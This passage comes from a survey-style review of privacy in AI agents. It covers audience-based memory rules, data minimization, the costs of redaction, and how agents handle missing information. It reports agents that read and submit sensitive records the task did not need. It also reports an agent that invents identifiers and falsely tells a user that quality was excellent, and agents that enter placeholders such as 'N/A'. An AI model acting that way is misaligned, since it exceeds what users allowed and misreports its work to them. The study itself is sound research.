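An assistant that remembers conversations with many people can reveal what it learned from one person to another. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule based on who was present. When the assistant records an item in its memory, the software labels the item with everyone in that conversation, according to the messaging service. This group is the item's audience. Before each later reply, the software checks who can currently see the conversation, and an item enters the context only if all of them were in its original audience:

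V(C) ⊆ Aud(m)

V(C) is the set of current viewers of conversation C, Aud(m) is the audience of memory item m, and ⊆ means that every member of the left set is also in the right set. The assistant's owner belongs to every audience. If the software can't tell who is present, it assumes that anyone might be and admits only public items.

Suppose the owner is planning a dinner with two friends, Alice and Bob. The owner has privately told the assistant about a diagnosis. Alice mentioned her pregnancy in a chat with the owner and the assistant, and all three friends agreed in a group chat to eat at eight. The assistant also knows the restaurant's opening hours, which are public. The table shows which items can enter the context.

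| Item | Audience | Owner alone | Owner and Alice | Owner and Bob | All three | Viewers unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Owner | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Pregnancy | Owner, Alice | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dinner at eight | Owner, Alice, Bob | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opening hours | Everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bob can ask about the time of the dinner in a private chat because he was in the group that agreed on it. He cannot get the assistant to reveal the pregnancy, however he asks, because the model that answers him has not received that information. The rule also limits the effect of planted messages. If Bob posts a false statement in the group chat and tells the assistant to share it with everyone, the assistant can still share it only with the three friends. It may repeat the statement to them, because the rule does not check whether an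 item is true.

Liu tested the rule on 79 invented scenarios, which included prying questions and planted content, and found no forbidden item in any context. An item was forbidden if a current viewer was outside its audience, and the rule excludes exactly those items, so software that applies it correctly will always produce this result. An attacker's wording makes no difference, because the software compares lists of people and does not interpret the request. The result is therefore not a measured success rate. If the 79 scenarios had been a random sample of attacks on an unpredictable system, zero failures would have been compatible with a true failure rate of almost 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

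The test could still have revealed a programming error, such as one that lets memory reach the context without passing the check, but it could not show what happens when the rule's assumptions are false. For example, if Bob is using Alice's account, the software will treat him as Alice and allow information about the pregnancy into the context.

Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, ran a larger test with 10,000 invented conversation histories. None of 200,000 contexts contained a forbidden item, which again follows from the rule. A memory that ignored audiences put forbidden items into 82% of its contexts. The test also measured how often the system found the permitted items that a question required, and the rule raised this score by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The memory supplied five items at a time, and the histories contained many similar facts about other people. Without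 the rule, those facts could displace useful items.

The rule covers only the recipient, one of the five parameters of contextual integrity. It also offers little protection when the owner is alone with the assistant, because every item is then allowed into the context. The assistant could still put the diagnosis into a web search, since the search company is not a participant in the conversation.

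### Judging in advance what a task needs

AirGapAgent and MINIM both have to judge what information a task needs before the agent has done it. Even a clear request leaves out details that may matter. For example, "Book a table for Friday" does not mention allergies, and the user may not know whether the restaurant wants a card number for a deposit. Cheong and colleagues point out that a website decides what to ask for independently of what the user has provided, so the two may not match. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) list working out what data a request in ordinary language requires as an open problem in data minimization, which they call the "semantic boundary problem".

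One way to find out what information a task needs is to try it repeatedly with different information. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) does this for messages that people send to chatbots. The program it describes can keep each sensitive item, make it more general or remove it. It starts with the most protective version of the message and restores detail step by step until the chatbot's answer is good enough. For open-ended requests, another model judges this by comparing the answer with the one the chatbot gave to the original message. A message with five sensitive items has up to 3^5 = 243 versions to try. A filter cannot test versions this way during a real booking, because each attempt would send a message to the restaurant.

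The researchers then asked nine models to choose the best version without trying any. The models did this poorly and usually shared too much, often making an item more general when they could have removed it. Even strong reasoning models had this problem. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may not know what information they need to solve a task.

How much information a task requires also depends on the model doing it. On open-ended requests, the program could remove 85.7% of the sensitive items and GPT-5 could still answer well, but it could remove only 19.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. A filter tuned for one model may therefore withhold too much from a weaker model or too little from a stronger one. These tests used single messages, and an agent's needs are harder to predict because they change with what it finds.

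Developers have a similar problem with access permissions. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), they usually have to choose between granting general-purpose agents too much access and interrupting the work with permission checks. Letting agents choose their own level of access does not reliably solve this. The paper cites a test of eleven agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a tool with more access than necessary in over 30% of cases.

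Asking the user at the time, as AirGapAgent can, avoids some of the guesswork, but this works only if the user is available and does not approve every request out of habit. In a travel-booking prototype by Kochar and colleagues, the agent declines an action that needs approval if the user cannot answer. This protects the user's data, but an agent working overnight might miss the last hotel room.

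The audience rule avoids predicting what a task will need, but it fixes each item's audience when the assistant records it. If the owner mentioned the nut allergy and the diagnosis in the same private conversation, the restaurant was in neither item's audience. When the assistant later writes to the restaurant, the rule blocks both, just as a filter for all medical data would.

### Mixed summaries and blocked items

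All these filters work best when each fact is separate. AirGapAgent's test used one labelled entry per fact, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. Real files contain letters and emails, where one sentence may include both something the task needs and something private. MINIM leaked more from free text than from structured pages. Its leakage was 13.5% on Reddit, where people write about themselves in public discussions, and below 2% on Gmail and the shopping site.

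Agents with long memories create more of these mixtures, because they summarize old conversations to save space. A summary might read "moved dinner from the sushi bar because Alice is pregnant". Bob already knows about the move, but he would also learn the reason from the summary. When a summary drew on several conversations, Liu's first system could not check each fact separately, so it withheld the whole summary from everyone except the owner.

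The later system is more precise. Where possible, it writes a separate summary for each audience. If it can't divide the material, it gives the summary only to people who belonged to the audience of every source. For example, a summary based on the group chat and Alice's private chat is available to the owner and Alice, while one based on Alice's and Bob's private chats is available only to the owner. The system does not use a summary if its records do not show where the contents came from. These rules prevent a summary from reaching anyone who couldn't see all of its sources, but each added source can shrink the audience and never enlarge it. An assistant that combines many conversations in one summary may end up with a memory that is useful only to its owner.

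The audience rule can even block a fact that everyone present knows. Suppose the owner tells Alice about a new job in one chat and tells Bob in another. The assistant stores two items, one for the owner and Alice and one for the owner and Bob. In a group chat with both friends, neither item passes the check, because each item's audience lacks one of them. Liu accepts this deliberately, because to combine the audiences, the software would have to recognize that the two items state the same fact, and a mistake could disclose something that only one friend knew.

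Liu's later system lets the owner make exceptions by granting a particular group access to a particular item. The owner could let the restaurant learn about the allergy but keep the diagnosis private. The system treats each permitted group separately, so giving Alice and Bob access individually does not allow the item to be used in a chat with both. The owner gets precise control, but has to think of the allergy before the assistant writes to the restaurant.

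Setting MINIM's necessity threshold involved the same choice. A higher threshold leaks less, but above about 3 the filter quickly began to remove elements that the task needed. MINIM uses the threshold that maximizes the share of critical elements preserved minus half the leakage. Someone more concerned about leaks could subtract all of the leakage instead, and might then choose a higher threshold.

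An agent may also be unable to tell that a filter has blocked something. In Liu's first system, a direct search for a person or thing returns "not found" both when the memory has no entry and when the current viewers aren't allowed to see it. This stops Bob from learning that a secret exists by asking about it repeatedly. It also rules out a catalogue like the one the WMD Commission proposed. Without a hint that the item exists, the agent may do the task worse, or search for the missing item in other files it can open.

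## What redacted context costs in task performance

Hiding an item can have anything from no effect on performance to complete failure as its result, depending on what the item contributed to the task. Most of the evidence comes from models answering single questions rather than from agents, and most of those models are now several generations old. The results still show which kinds of task models do worse on when information is hidden.

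### Four ways to hide a name

Suppose an agent helping a restaurant plan its evening reads this note: "Alice arrives at 7 and Bob at 8. Bob is allergic to nuts." The agent has to work out when the kitchen should have the nut-free meal ready. A program can hide the guests' names from the agent in four ways.

| Method | What the agent reads | Can it work out the time? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Alice arrives at 7 and Bob at 8. Bob is allergic to nuts. | Yes, 8 |
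| Deletion | REDACTED arrives at 7 and REDACTED at 8. REDACTED is allergic to nuts. | No |
| Masking | A•••• arrives at 7 and B•• at 8. B•• is allergic to nuts. | Yes, 8 |
| Generalization | A guest arrives at 7 and a guest at 8. A guest is allergic to nuts. | No |
| Pseudonymization | PERSON-1 arrives at 7 and PERSON-2 at 8. PERSON-2 is allergic to nuts. | Yes, 8 |

The agent doesn't need the name Bob, but it needs to identify the guest with the allergy as the one who arrives at 8. Pseudonymization preserves that link because each guest keeps the same stand-in throughout. Deletion and generalization break it. Masking preserves it here but would fail if the guests were Bob and Ben. Similarly, a finer generalization to "a woman" and "a man" would distinguish Alice from Bob but not Ben from Bob.

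Pseudonymization is also reversible, because the software can keep a list of which stand-in belongs to whom and put the real names back into the agent's answer. It can't restore the names after deletion, because the same marker replaces both guests. Numbered labels can also hide more than generalization does. When Zhou and colleagues had other models guess hidden items from the rest of a message, the models recovered 3% to 8% of the items behind labels such as NAME1 and 6% to 15% of the generalized ones.

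A stand-in doesn't help when the agent needs the information it replaces. If the program also hid the allergy, the note might end "PERSON-2 is allergic to FOOD-1", which keeps every link between people and things but doesn't tell a cook which food to avoid.

### Losing track of who is who

Redaction can severely reduce performance when it hides which mentions refer to the same person or thing. In *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) replaced every name with one tag, every date with another, and so on. In one of their tasks, seven friends each buy a book and then swap books in pairs, and the model has to work out who ends up with which book. On tasks of this kind, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 100% of the original questions correctly but only 4.8% of the redacted ones, compared with about 14% for guessing among seven options. In the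 researchers' example of a redacted question, Claude pointed out that information was missing and gave no answer, which may explain the below-chance score.

When the researchers removed only places, organizations and dates, accuracy recovered to 93%. Keeping the names also kept the links, so this result doesn't show whether Claude needed the names themselves or only the links.

In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of losing names separately from the effect of also losing the links between mentions of the same item. They gave GPT-4o mini problems from MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning over long texts. An average text mentions about nine different people, places and other items, 67 times in total. GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with consistent stand-ins, 0.58 with generalization and 0.52 with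 deletion. The paper gives the score for the original texts as 0.70 in one place and 0.73 in another. Losing only the names therefore lowered the score by at most 0.03, while losing the links as well lowered it by 0.12 to 0.21, depending on the method and the original score.

Part of that difference comes from scoring. The researchers put the original names back into each answer before grading it, which is impossible when several people share a placeholder. But a real user would have the same problem, because an answer that names "REDACTED" doesn't identify anyone. Telling GPT-4o mini that the text was anonymized had no consistent effect.

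Stand-ins also have to be easy to tell apart. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) renamed the variables in computer programs, without changing what the programs did, and asked models to predict their output. On competitive-programming problems, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 65.3% with names like "var1" and "var2", and to 56.4% with strings of nearly identical characters.

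Misleading names are another risk. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites earlier work in which such names harmed code analysis more than random strings did. In Le and colleagues' competition problems, however, misleading names did less harm than nearly identical names for all four models. Plain numbered labels avoid both problems.

### When the hidden item is the substance

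In their main experiment, Deußer and colleagues gave five models 6,210 questions from eleven tests, with and without pseudonymization. A language model found items that looked like personal information and replaced them with numbered labels. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after this replacement.

| Test | GPT-4o mini | Teuken-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
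| ARC (school science) | 62 → 64 | 0 → 0 | 84 → 79 | 29 → 30 | 95 → 91 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 24 → 21 | 18 → 18 | 23 → 20 | 25 → 22 | 23 → 19 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence) | 74 → 72 | 30 → 29 | 66 → 64 | 76 → 76 | 72 → 70 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 77 → 74 | 1 → 0 | 50 → 49 | 0 → 0 | 82 → 78 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81 → 77 | 28 → 27 | 75 → 70 | 62 → 57 | 83 → 79 |
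| MedQA (medicine) | 88 → 83 | 37 → 34 | 91 → 88 | 94 → 87 | 87 → 83 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 63 → 55 | 21 → 18 | 47 → 42 | 55 → 49 | 71 → 61 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 70 → 70 | 52 → 54 | 63 → 62 | 62 → 59 | 75 → 73 |
| RGB (answering from retrieved documents) | 80 → 32 | 53 → 31 | 69 → 34 | 63 → 39 | 82 → 38 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 61 → 60 | 45 → 51 | 70 → 78 | 67 → 68 | 69 → 74 |
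| WMT 2014 (English to German) | 30 → 27 | 26 → 24 | 24 → 19 | 17 → 16 | 30 → 27 |

RGB alone accounts for more than half of each model's average loss. It requires a model to combine facts from several retrieved documents and ignore irrelevant ones, much as an agent does when it answers a question from a user's emails. A likely reason for the large loss is that questions about retrieved documents are often about the names, dates and amounts themselves, while names in a reasoning puzzle are only labels. The number of hidden items doesn't explain the loss, since MuSR texts contain nearly as many and the models lost little on them. Across all the tests, the researchers found no significant correlation between the number of items and the loss.

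In two of the researchers' examples, labels hid information needed to answer the question. One question asked what causes a solar eclipse, but the tool had replaced the Earth and the Sun with numbered places. The other gave the euro's price as $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today. The labels that replaced these amounts showed that they differed but not which was larger, and the model concluded that the euro had lost value. Multiplying both amounts by the same secret number would have hidden them and kept their order. Neither the Sun nor an exchange rate is personal information, so a more selective tool would have avoided both errors.

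Redaction also lowers accuracy in arithmetic. In Pal and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 96.9% to 44.6% with full redaction, but only to 90.1% when they hid just names, places and organizations.

The names in a program often describe its purpose. Le and colleagues asked models to summarize classes, which are units of code that group related functions, before and after replacing the names in them. The change reduced GPT-4o's score from 87.3 to 58.7 and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o recognized one program as the game Minesweeper with the original names, but after the renaming it described the code line by line and never identified the game. The renamed program still ran, so mentions of the same item were still linked, and the loss came from the meaning of the names. On competition problems, GPT-4o's summary score fell only from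 73.4 to 70.1. Names in those programs were typically two characters long, compared with about eight in the classes, and conveyed little to begin with.

In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini read 2,488 earnings-call transcripts and score how likely each company was to suffer a credit-rating downgrade within a year. All the calls took place after the model's training data ended, so that data could not have included the outcomes. When the model read the original transcripts, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6.1-percentage-point higher chance of a downgrade. With two anonymized versions, that difference fell to 4.7 and 4.9 points.

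The researchers give the example of a company that lays off 10,000 people, which may signal deep trouble at a struggling retailer but good cost control at a profitable technology company. After anonymization, both announcements become the same sentence about FIRM-1 and NUMBER-1. Numbers and the names of companies and executives mattered more than places. About 41% of the loss arose because the model lost a piece of evidence or cited a different passage, and the other 59% because it cited the same passage but judged the risk differently. The second kind of error is hard for a user to spot because the quotation is correct.

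The two methods reduced predictive power by about the same amount, but the simpler one still let GPT-4o mini identify 67% of the companies, compared with 9% for the stronger one.

In Deußer and colleagues' study, hiding items lowered the five models' scores on medical exam questions by three to seven points. Heavier methods lowered accuracy more. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on such questions of 59.5% after a tool removed standard identifiers, 45.9% after a language model also disguised the writing style, and 9.8% after a method that adds random noise to the wording. The language model's instructions were to keep every fact essential to the diagnosis but also to generalize the patient's age and gender, which are often essential themselves.

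Mistakes in clinical notes can be worse than omissions. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a review of language models that remove identifying details from such notes, warns that errors may change clinically relevant facts. It found only one earlier study that measured whether the clinical information remained intact.

In Pal and colleagues' tests, redaction barely reduced performance at sorting contract clauses by type. A small model called BART scored 87.0 on the original clauses and 85.7 on redacted ones. The wording of a clause usually reveals its type, regardless of who signed the contract. Redaction would presumably reduce performance much more on a question about which party owes the other money, if both parties had the same tag.

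### Cases where removal helps

Hiding names sometimes improves a model's answers. Four of the five models in Deußer and colleagues' study did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Llama-3.1-8B gained eight points, while GPT-4o mini lost one. The researchers suggest that a familiar name can prompt a model to recall something false about it. But some gains were accidental. In one medical question, the redaction tool replaced three of the four answer options with labels, and the model received full marks for choosing the only option left unredacted.

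Names can also prompt a model to recall an answer instead of working it out. Le and colleagues changed the inputs to competition programs so that the correct outputs changed too. GPT-4o gave the output for the old input in 13 cases, compared with 5 when the variable names were nearly identical strings and 2 when they were misleading.

The same problem affects researchers who test forecasts on old news, because a model may already know what happened next. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) therefore hid company names in headlines, as well as product names, which can be just as revealing. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) cites earlier research showing that telling a model to ignore later events is not enough, and instead replaces identifying details with similar ones from another text.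 Hiding such details helps only if the model would otherwise have used its memory. Wu and colleagues also tested calls from before the end of the model's training data and found little sign that the model had relied on memory, so anonymizing those calls removed useful information without correcting much bias.

Leaving out whole documents can help too, if they are irrelevant. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) tested three models on 175,864 pieces of code in which a program had replaced some of the names with meaningless ones. The right amount of context differed between steps of the job. The models were best at spotting the meaningless names when they could inspect the code freely, but they suggested the best replacements when they saw only the surrounding class and the directly connected functions. Liu's audience rule for an assistant's memory helped in a similar way, by keeping facts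 about other people from crowding out useful ones.

### Whether stronger models lose more

Deußer and colleagues conclude that anonymization reduces performance most in more capable models. Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 points on average, while Teuken-7B lost 2.3. But Teuken-7B scored zero or almost zero on two of the tests before anonymization, so its scores there could hardly fall. Each of the five models lost between 8% and 11% of its original average, so the results are weak evidence that stronger models depend more on names.

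Zhou and colleagues' program could hide far more from GPT-5 than from the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B before the answers became worse. This seems to conflict with Deußer and colleagues' results, but the two studies measure different things. Suppose a message contains five sensitive items and the task requires one of them. If a tool hides all five, the task fails, and Deußer and colleagues would record a loss. Zhou and colleagues' program would restore the required item and report that it could hide the other four, or 80%. A strong model may cope well without those four and still fail without the required one.

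The choice of questions also affects the results. Zhou and colleagues could hide 98.0% of the sensitive items in medical and legal questions for GPT-4.1, but they had kept only questions that all nine of their models answered correctly five times in a row. This excludes hard questions where a small detail might decide the answer. They measured how much an ideal filter could remove, whereas Deußer and colleagues measured the damage from a filter that ignores the task.

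The figure for Qwen2.5-0.5B on open-ended requests, 19.3%, may be low partly because a tiny model's answers change easily when the wording does. The figure for Qwen2.5-7B, which is closer in size to the smallest models in the other study, was 69.9%.

### How reliable the measurements are

To measure the loss from redaction, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, replaced sensitive items in invented prompts with consistent labels and had a model compare the answers with those to the original prompts. The model preferred the answer to the original prompt in 78% of 50 cases with personal information and 80% of 50 cases with passwords and other secrets. A different judge preferred it in 75% of 20 cases.

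The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from about 53% to 89%. The judges were small models, with three to four billion parameters, and one of them had written all the answers. Preferences also don't measure how much worse an answer was, so a slightly vaguer reply counts the same as one that got the allergy wrong.

Another common method is to measure how similar the redacted text is to the original. In *TAU-EVAL*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2025) tested whether similarity predicts performance. They trained classifiers on original texts, tested them on versions from many anonymizers, and compared the results with five similarity and fluency scores. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two measures rank the anonymizers in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The averages across eight tasks ranged from 0.42 to 0.58. Ignoring ties,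 a tau of 0.58 means the two rankings agree on about 79% of pairs of anonymizers. For hate-speech detection, one widely used score had a tau of 0.007, no better than chance. The correlation was consistently strong only for a medical task with short texts.

The restaurant note shows why similarity can mislead. Changing "Bob is allergic" to "Alice is allergic" alters only one word in thirteen, but the meal is then ready an hour too early. Rewording the whole note, though, could leave the answer unchanged.

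Some measured losses also have nothing to do with privacy. In the same study, the hate-speech detection score fell from 83.0 to 41.6 when Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the texts to remove personal information, but only to 80.0 when Presidio, a simpler tool, removed it. The researchers suspect that the language models avoided repeating hateful text. Part of the difference also arose because Presidio hid only 66% of sensitive items, compared with 98% for Gemini.

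Redaction tools that remove too much text add to the loss in task performance. According to *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026), large language models found most identifiers in hospital notes but also flagged too much other text. There is often no agreed standard for judging such errors. For *REDACTIONBENCH*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) labelled 200 documents and asked 85 people to redact 48 of them. People agreed with 89.4% of the labels for items that always need hiding, but with only 47.7% of the labels for items whose sensitivity depends on context.

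Redaction may also protect less than the loss in task performance suggests. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that people overestimate this protection, because the remaining text often reveals what the tool removed. Agyemang and colleagues tested 20 passages that identified someone only by description, such as a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. Their judge could identify the person or organization in 95% of them both before and after redaction.

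### Tasks likely to lose the most

A developer can often predict the loss by imagining a swap. If every "Bob" in the note became "Tom", the nut-free meal would still be due at 8, so a consistent stand-in for Bob costs nothing. If "nuts" became "shellfish", the kitchen would have to cook something different, so the agent needs the real word. A large loss is likely when:

- the answer is itself one of the hidden items, as when a user asks an agent to find a date in old emails;
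- the task compares or calculates with hidden numbers;
- a name tells the model what something does, or brings in useful background knowledge, as a company's name does;
- several people or things appear in the text and the tool gives them the same label.

Redaction usually reduces accuracy only slightly on tasks that depend on a text's general tone or standard wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether film reviews were positive with 95.8% accuracy before Pal and colleagues' redaction and 95.5% after it.

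Redaction may reduce an agent's performance more than a single-question test suggests, because errors can accumulate over a task. If redaction made each step fail 5% of the time, independently, an agent that had to get ten steps right would succeed about 60% of the time (0.95^10). An agent that noticed and corrected its mistakes would do better.

Wu and colleagues offer a way to find the documents that suffer most without waiting to see which answers turn out wrong. A model scores each document twice, once from the original text (R) and once from the anonymized text (A), with both scores put on the same standard scale. If ρ is the correlation between the two across all documents, then:

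Gap = |A/ρ − R|

In their data, ρ was about 0.9. For a document with R = 1, the gap is therefore 0 when A = 0.9 and 0.5 when A = 0.45. Anonymized scores predicted downgrades less well where the gap was larger. A model has to read the originals to calculate the gap, so a developer would need a sample of documents that a trusted model, perhaps one on the company's own computers, may see in full.

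## What an agent does when information it needs is missing

An information gap arises when a task requires something that the agent's authorized sources do not contain. The agent can then look elsewhere, including in files the user did not mean it to open, whereas a model answering a question about a redacted text has only that text.

Suppose the user gives the booking assistant a note with only a name and a phone number, and the restaurant's web form has a required field for allergies. The assistant can still open a folder containing a doctor's letter that mentions both the nut allergy and the diagnosis. It has four main options.

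| Response | In the booking | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it blank | Submits the form without the allergy, or stops and explains why | The site may reject the form, and the user may have no table |
| Ask | Asks the user about allergies | The booking is right if the user answers, but it has to wait |
| Invent | Enters "none" | The restaurant accepts the booking and may serve nuts |
| Fetch | Opens the doctor's letter | The allergy is correct, but the diagnosis is now in the context |

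Researchers score these responses differently. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, accepts asking, working out the value correctly from the context, or explaining what is missing, but not making a value up. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, is stricter about guesses. It counts a placeholder such as "N/A" as fabrication if the agent should have asked, and it counts a guess as fabrication even if it happens to produce the right result.

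### What an agent reads along with the missing item

Fetching is risky because a record rarely contains only the item the agent is looking for. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how much unneeded material agents read during ordinary work. It tested ten agents on 1,182 tasks with invented records and no attacker. Every task could be done without reading unneeded data. For example, an agent that needed two laboratory values could request only those, but the same tool would return the patient's whole record if asked for every field. Agents could also go wrong by loading a patient's full history when the task concerned only today, or by opening a staff list stored next to the right file.

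Sensitive data that the task did not need entered the agent's context in 7% to 52% of cases, with the lowest rate for the agent using Llama-3.2-3B and the highest for the one using Claude Sonnet 4. After each task, the researchers switched off the agent's tools and asked it a question aimed at one sensitive fact. The agents revealed the fact in 17% to 58% of cases. Some of these disclosures came from runs in which no unneeded sensitive data was recorded entering the context.

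Across the ten agents, those that completed more tasks generally read more data they didn't need (rank correlation 0.82). But an agent could do the work well without reading widely. GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 (85.7% against 86.5%) and read unneeded sensitive data in only 21% of cases.

### The GapLeak experiments

In Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the agent could always get what it needed without opening anything it should not. In each of the four tasks in Cheong and colleagues' GapLeak, however, the user's summary lacked an item that the form required, and the agent could find it only in more sensitive records, such as a full candidate profile or insurance file.

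The agents ran in BrowserUse, DoBrowser and Agent-E, three programs, called frameworks, that let a model operate a web browser. The main models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The only Google model available in DoBrowser was Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-5.4 Mini would not work in Agent-E. This left 64 combinations of model, framework and form, and the researchers ran each ten times under each main condition.

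Each form had a neutral version and a version that nudged the agent towards optional fields by suggesting that extra detail would be helpful. For example, the nudging version of the travel form included the line "If billing details may affect handoff, an invoice or card note can help." The nudging versions never told the agent to open a sensitive record or abandon its task.

A run counted as a task success only if the agent entered valid values in all required fields. It counted as a policy-compliant success only if the agent also submitted no information about the user or other people beyond what the task strictly needs. Neither measure counts what the agent opened, so an agent could read the user's entire medical history and still achieve a policy-compliant success if it submitted none of it. The table's last column is policy-compliant success divided by task success.

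| Form | What the agent received | Task success | Policy-compliant success | Successes without disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Complete summary | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Neutral | Ordinary records, no summary | 62.0% | 29.7% | 48% |
| Nudging | Complete summary | 59.1% | 31.1% | 53% |
| Nudging | Summary with a gap | 41.1% | 10.3% | 25% |
| Nudging | Summary with a gap, plus advice on privacy | 38.3% | 20.8% | 54% |
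| Nudging | Summary with a gap, plus strict rules | 29.8% | 23.3% | 78% |

The top row shows that agents can complete these forms without disclosing anything extra. But it covers only six models and the paper does not name the framework, so comparing it with the fourth row exaggerates the effect of the gap and the nudging. Comparing the third and fourth rows gives a fairer estimate of the gap's own effect, because both use the same nudging forms and the same 64 combinations. The gap reduced task success by 18 percentage points and halved the share of successes without disclosure. The paper also reports task success of 52.8% with a gap before any privacy instructions, but does not say which runs that covers. The 41.1% is the average for all three frameworks.

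Cheong and colleagues report average disclosure of about 37%. This is the average of two graded scores for successful runs, not the share of runs with a leak. One, at 36.2%, is the over-disclosure score for the user's own information. The other, at 38.6%, is the share of available details about other people, such as relatives and referees, that ended up in the form. Excluding failed runs makes Agent-E look better, because it disclosed least but completed only 10% to 20% of its tasks on each form.

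Agents often opened more records when information was missing. In the product return task, Claude Haiku 4.5 opened 2% of the sensitive pages when its summary was complete and 12% when an item was missing. Its score for disclosing the user's own information rose from 0% to 58.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 opened most of the sensitive pages in either case, so missing information was not the only reason agents opened them.

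Travel booking was an exception, because several models disclosed more when their summary was complete. When the summary had a gap, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the optional fields blank and used only the summary and the calendar. When it was complete, they opened sensitive records and added other people's contact details and payment information. The researchers suggest that the form's suggestions influenced the agents more once they no longer had to work around a missing item. It is unclear how these agents completed the form when the summary had a gap, since the missing item was supposed to be only in the sensitive records. They also did not all remain restrained in another ten runs under the same conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro again disclosed little, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted on average 78% of the details about other people.

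### Inventing the missing item

On the job application, three of the models made up an email address instead of looking for the real one. Cheong and colleagues suggest that agents are more likely to invent an email address because its format is predictable, and more likely to search for an order number or insurance ID because these are harder to guess. This is plausible, but each form had only one missing item, and the forms also differed in other ways.

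Agents sometimes invent identifiers that are hard to guess. In *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), an agent analysed factory data with tools that accepted any text as an identifier. In 72 tool calls, the agent made up 43% of the identifier values. In one case, a user asked about quality problems at a bonding station. The agent invented a plausible identifier, and the database returned no records for it. The agent took this to mean there had been no failures and reported that quality was excellent.

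This error is worse than a made-up email address that fails validation, because nothing alerts the user. Similarly, neither a privacy score nor a restaurant's website would catch a wrong "None" in the allergy field, because it discloses nothing and looks like a normal answer.

### Instructions to stay within bounds

Cheong and colleagues tried two sets of privacy instructions. The milder set said that the summary and other low-sensitivity sources should normally be enough. The stricter set told the agent not to rely on other files and listed what it could submit. Both told the agent to leave a field blank if the permitted sources did not contain the answer.

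The strict rules raised policy-compliant success from 10.3% to 23.3% but lowered task success to 29.8%. The paper's introduction gives a 77% disclosure rate for completed tasks under these rules, but the paper's results imply a rate of about 22% if both success figures cover the same runs. The 77% matches the share of all runs that either failed or disclosed something (100 − 23.3). The rules therefore prevented much more disclosure than the introduction suggests.

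Their effect varied from form to form:

- On the job application they made little difference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept disclosing about as much as before.
- On the product return, policy-compliant success in BrowserUse rose from 21.7% to 56.7%.
- On the travel booking, disclosure of the user's own information fell from 34.9% to 8.8%, but task success fell from 50% to 31.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never succeeded, because they entered placeholders such as "N/A" in required fields.
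- On the medical form, disclosure fell to zero and task success fell from 41.7% to about 30%. The agents still opened many of the sensitive records but no longer submitted what they found.

Some of the drop in success was unavoidable, because an agent that obeyed the strict rules could complete the form correctly only by guessing. The agents that entered placeholders on the travel form may have been trying to obey. Conversely, many of the policy-compliant successes on the product return presumably came from agents that opened a forbidden page, took the one piece of information they needed and submitted nothing else.

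Instructions also have modest effects when the agent has a better option. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) gave five open-weight models 55 tasks, each missing one piece of information. The agent could get the same answer by asking the user, reading a public page or opening a confidential account. For example, to book a ride from an airport, it could find the arrival terminal on a flight-tracking page or in the user's travel account, which also held passport details.

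Without guidance, the agents opened the confidential source in 30% of the runs they completed, even though they didn't need it. Telling them to prefer the least intrusive sufficient source reduced this only to 28.9%. Labels that rated each source's intrusiveness as "minimal", "low" or "extreme" reduced it to 22.7%, and the labels and the instruction together reduced it to about 15%. The two seem to work best together because the instruction gives the agent a reason to act on the labels.

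A more specific instruction worked much better in *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether workplace agents confirm that they are authorized before they open a restricted record. The instruction was a checklist of conditions to confirm, and it didn't reveal whether they were met. It raised success on twelve tasks with restricted records to between 97.2% and 100% for all four models, a gain of 14 to 67 percentage points. The agents could evidently apply the rule but had often not thought to check it before acting. An agent that followed the checklist could still succeed, whereas GapLeak's strict rules prohibited the only reliable way to complete the form.

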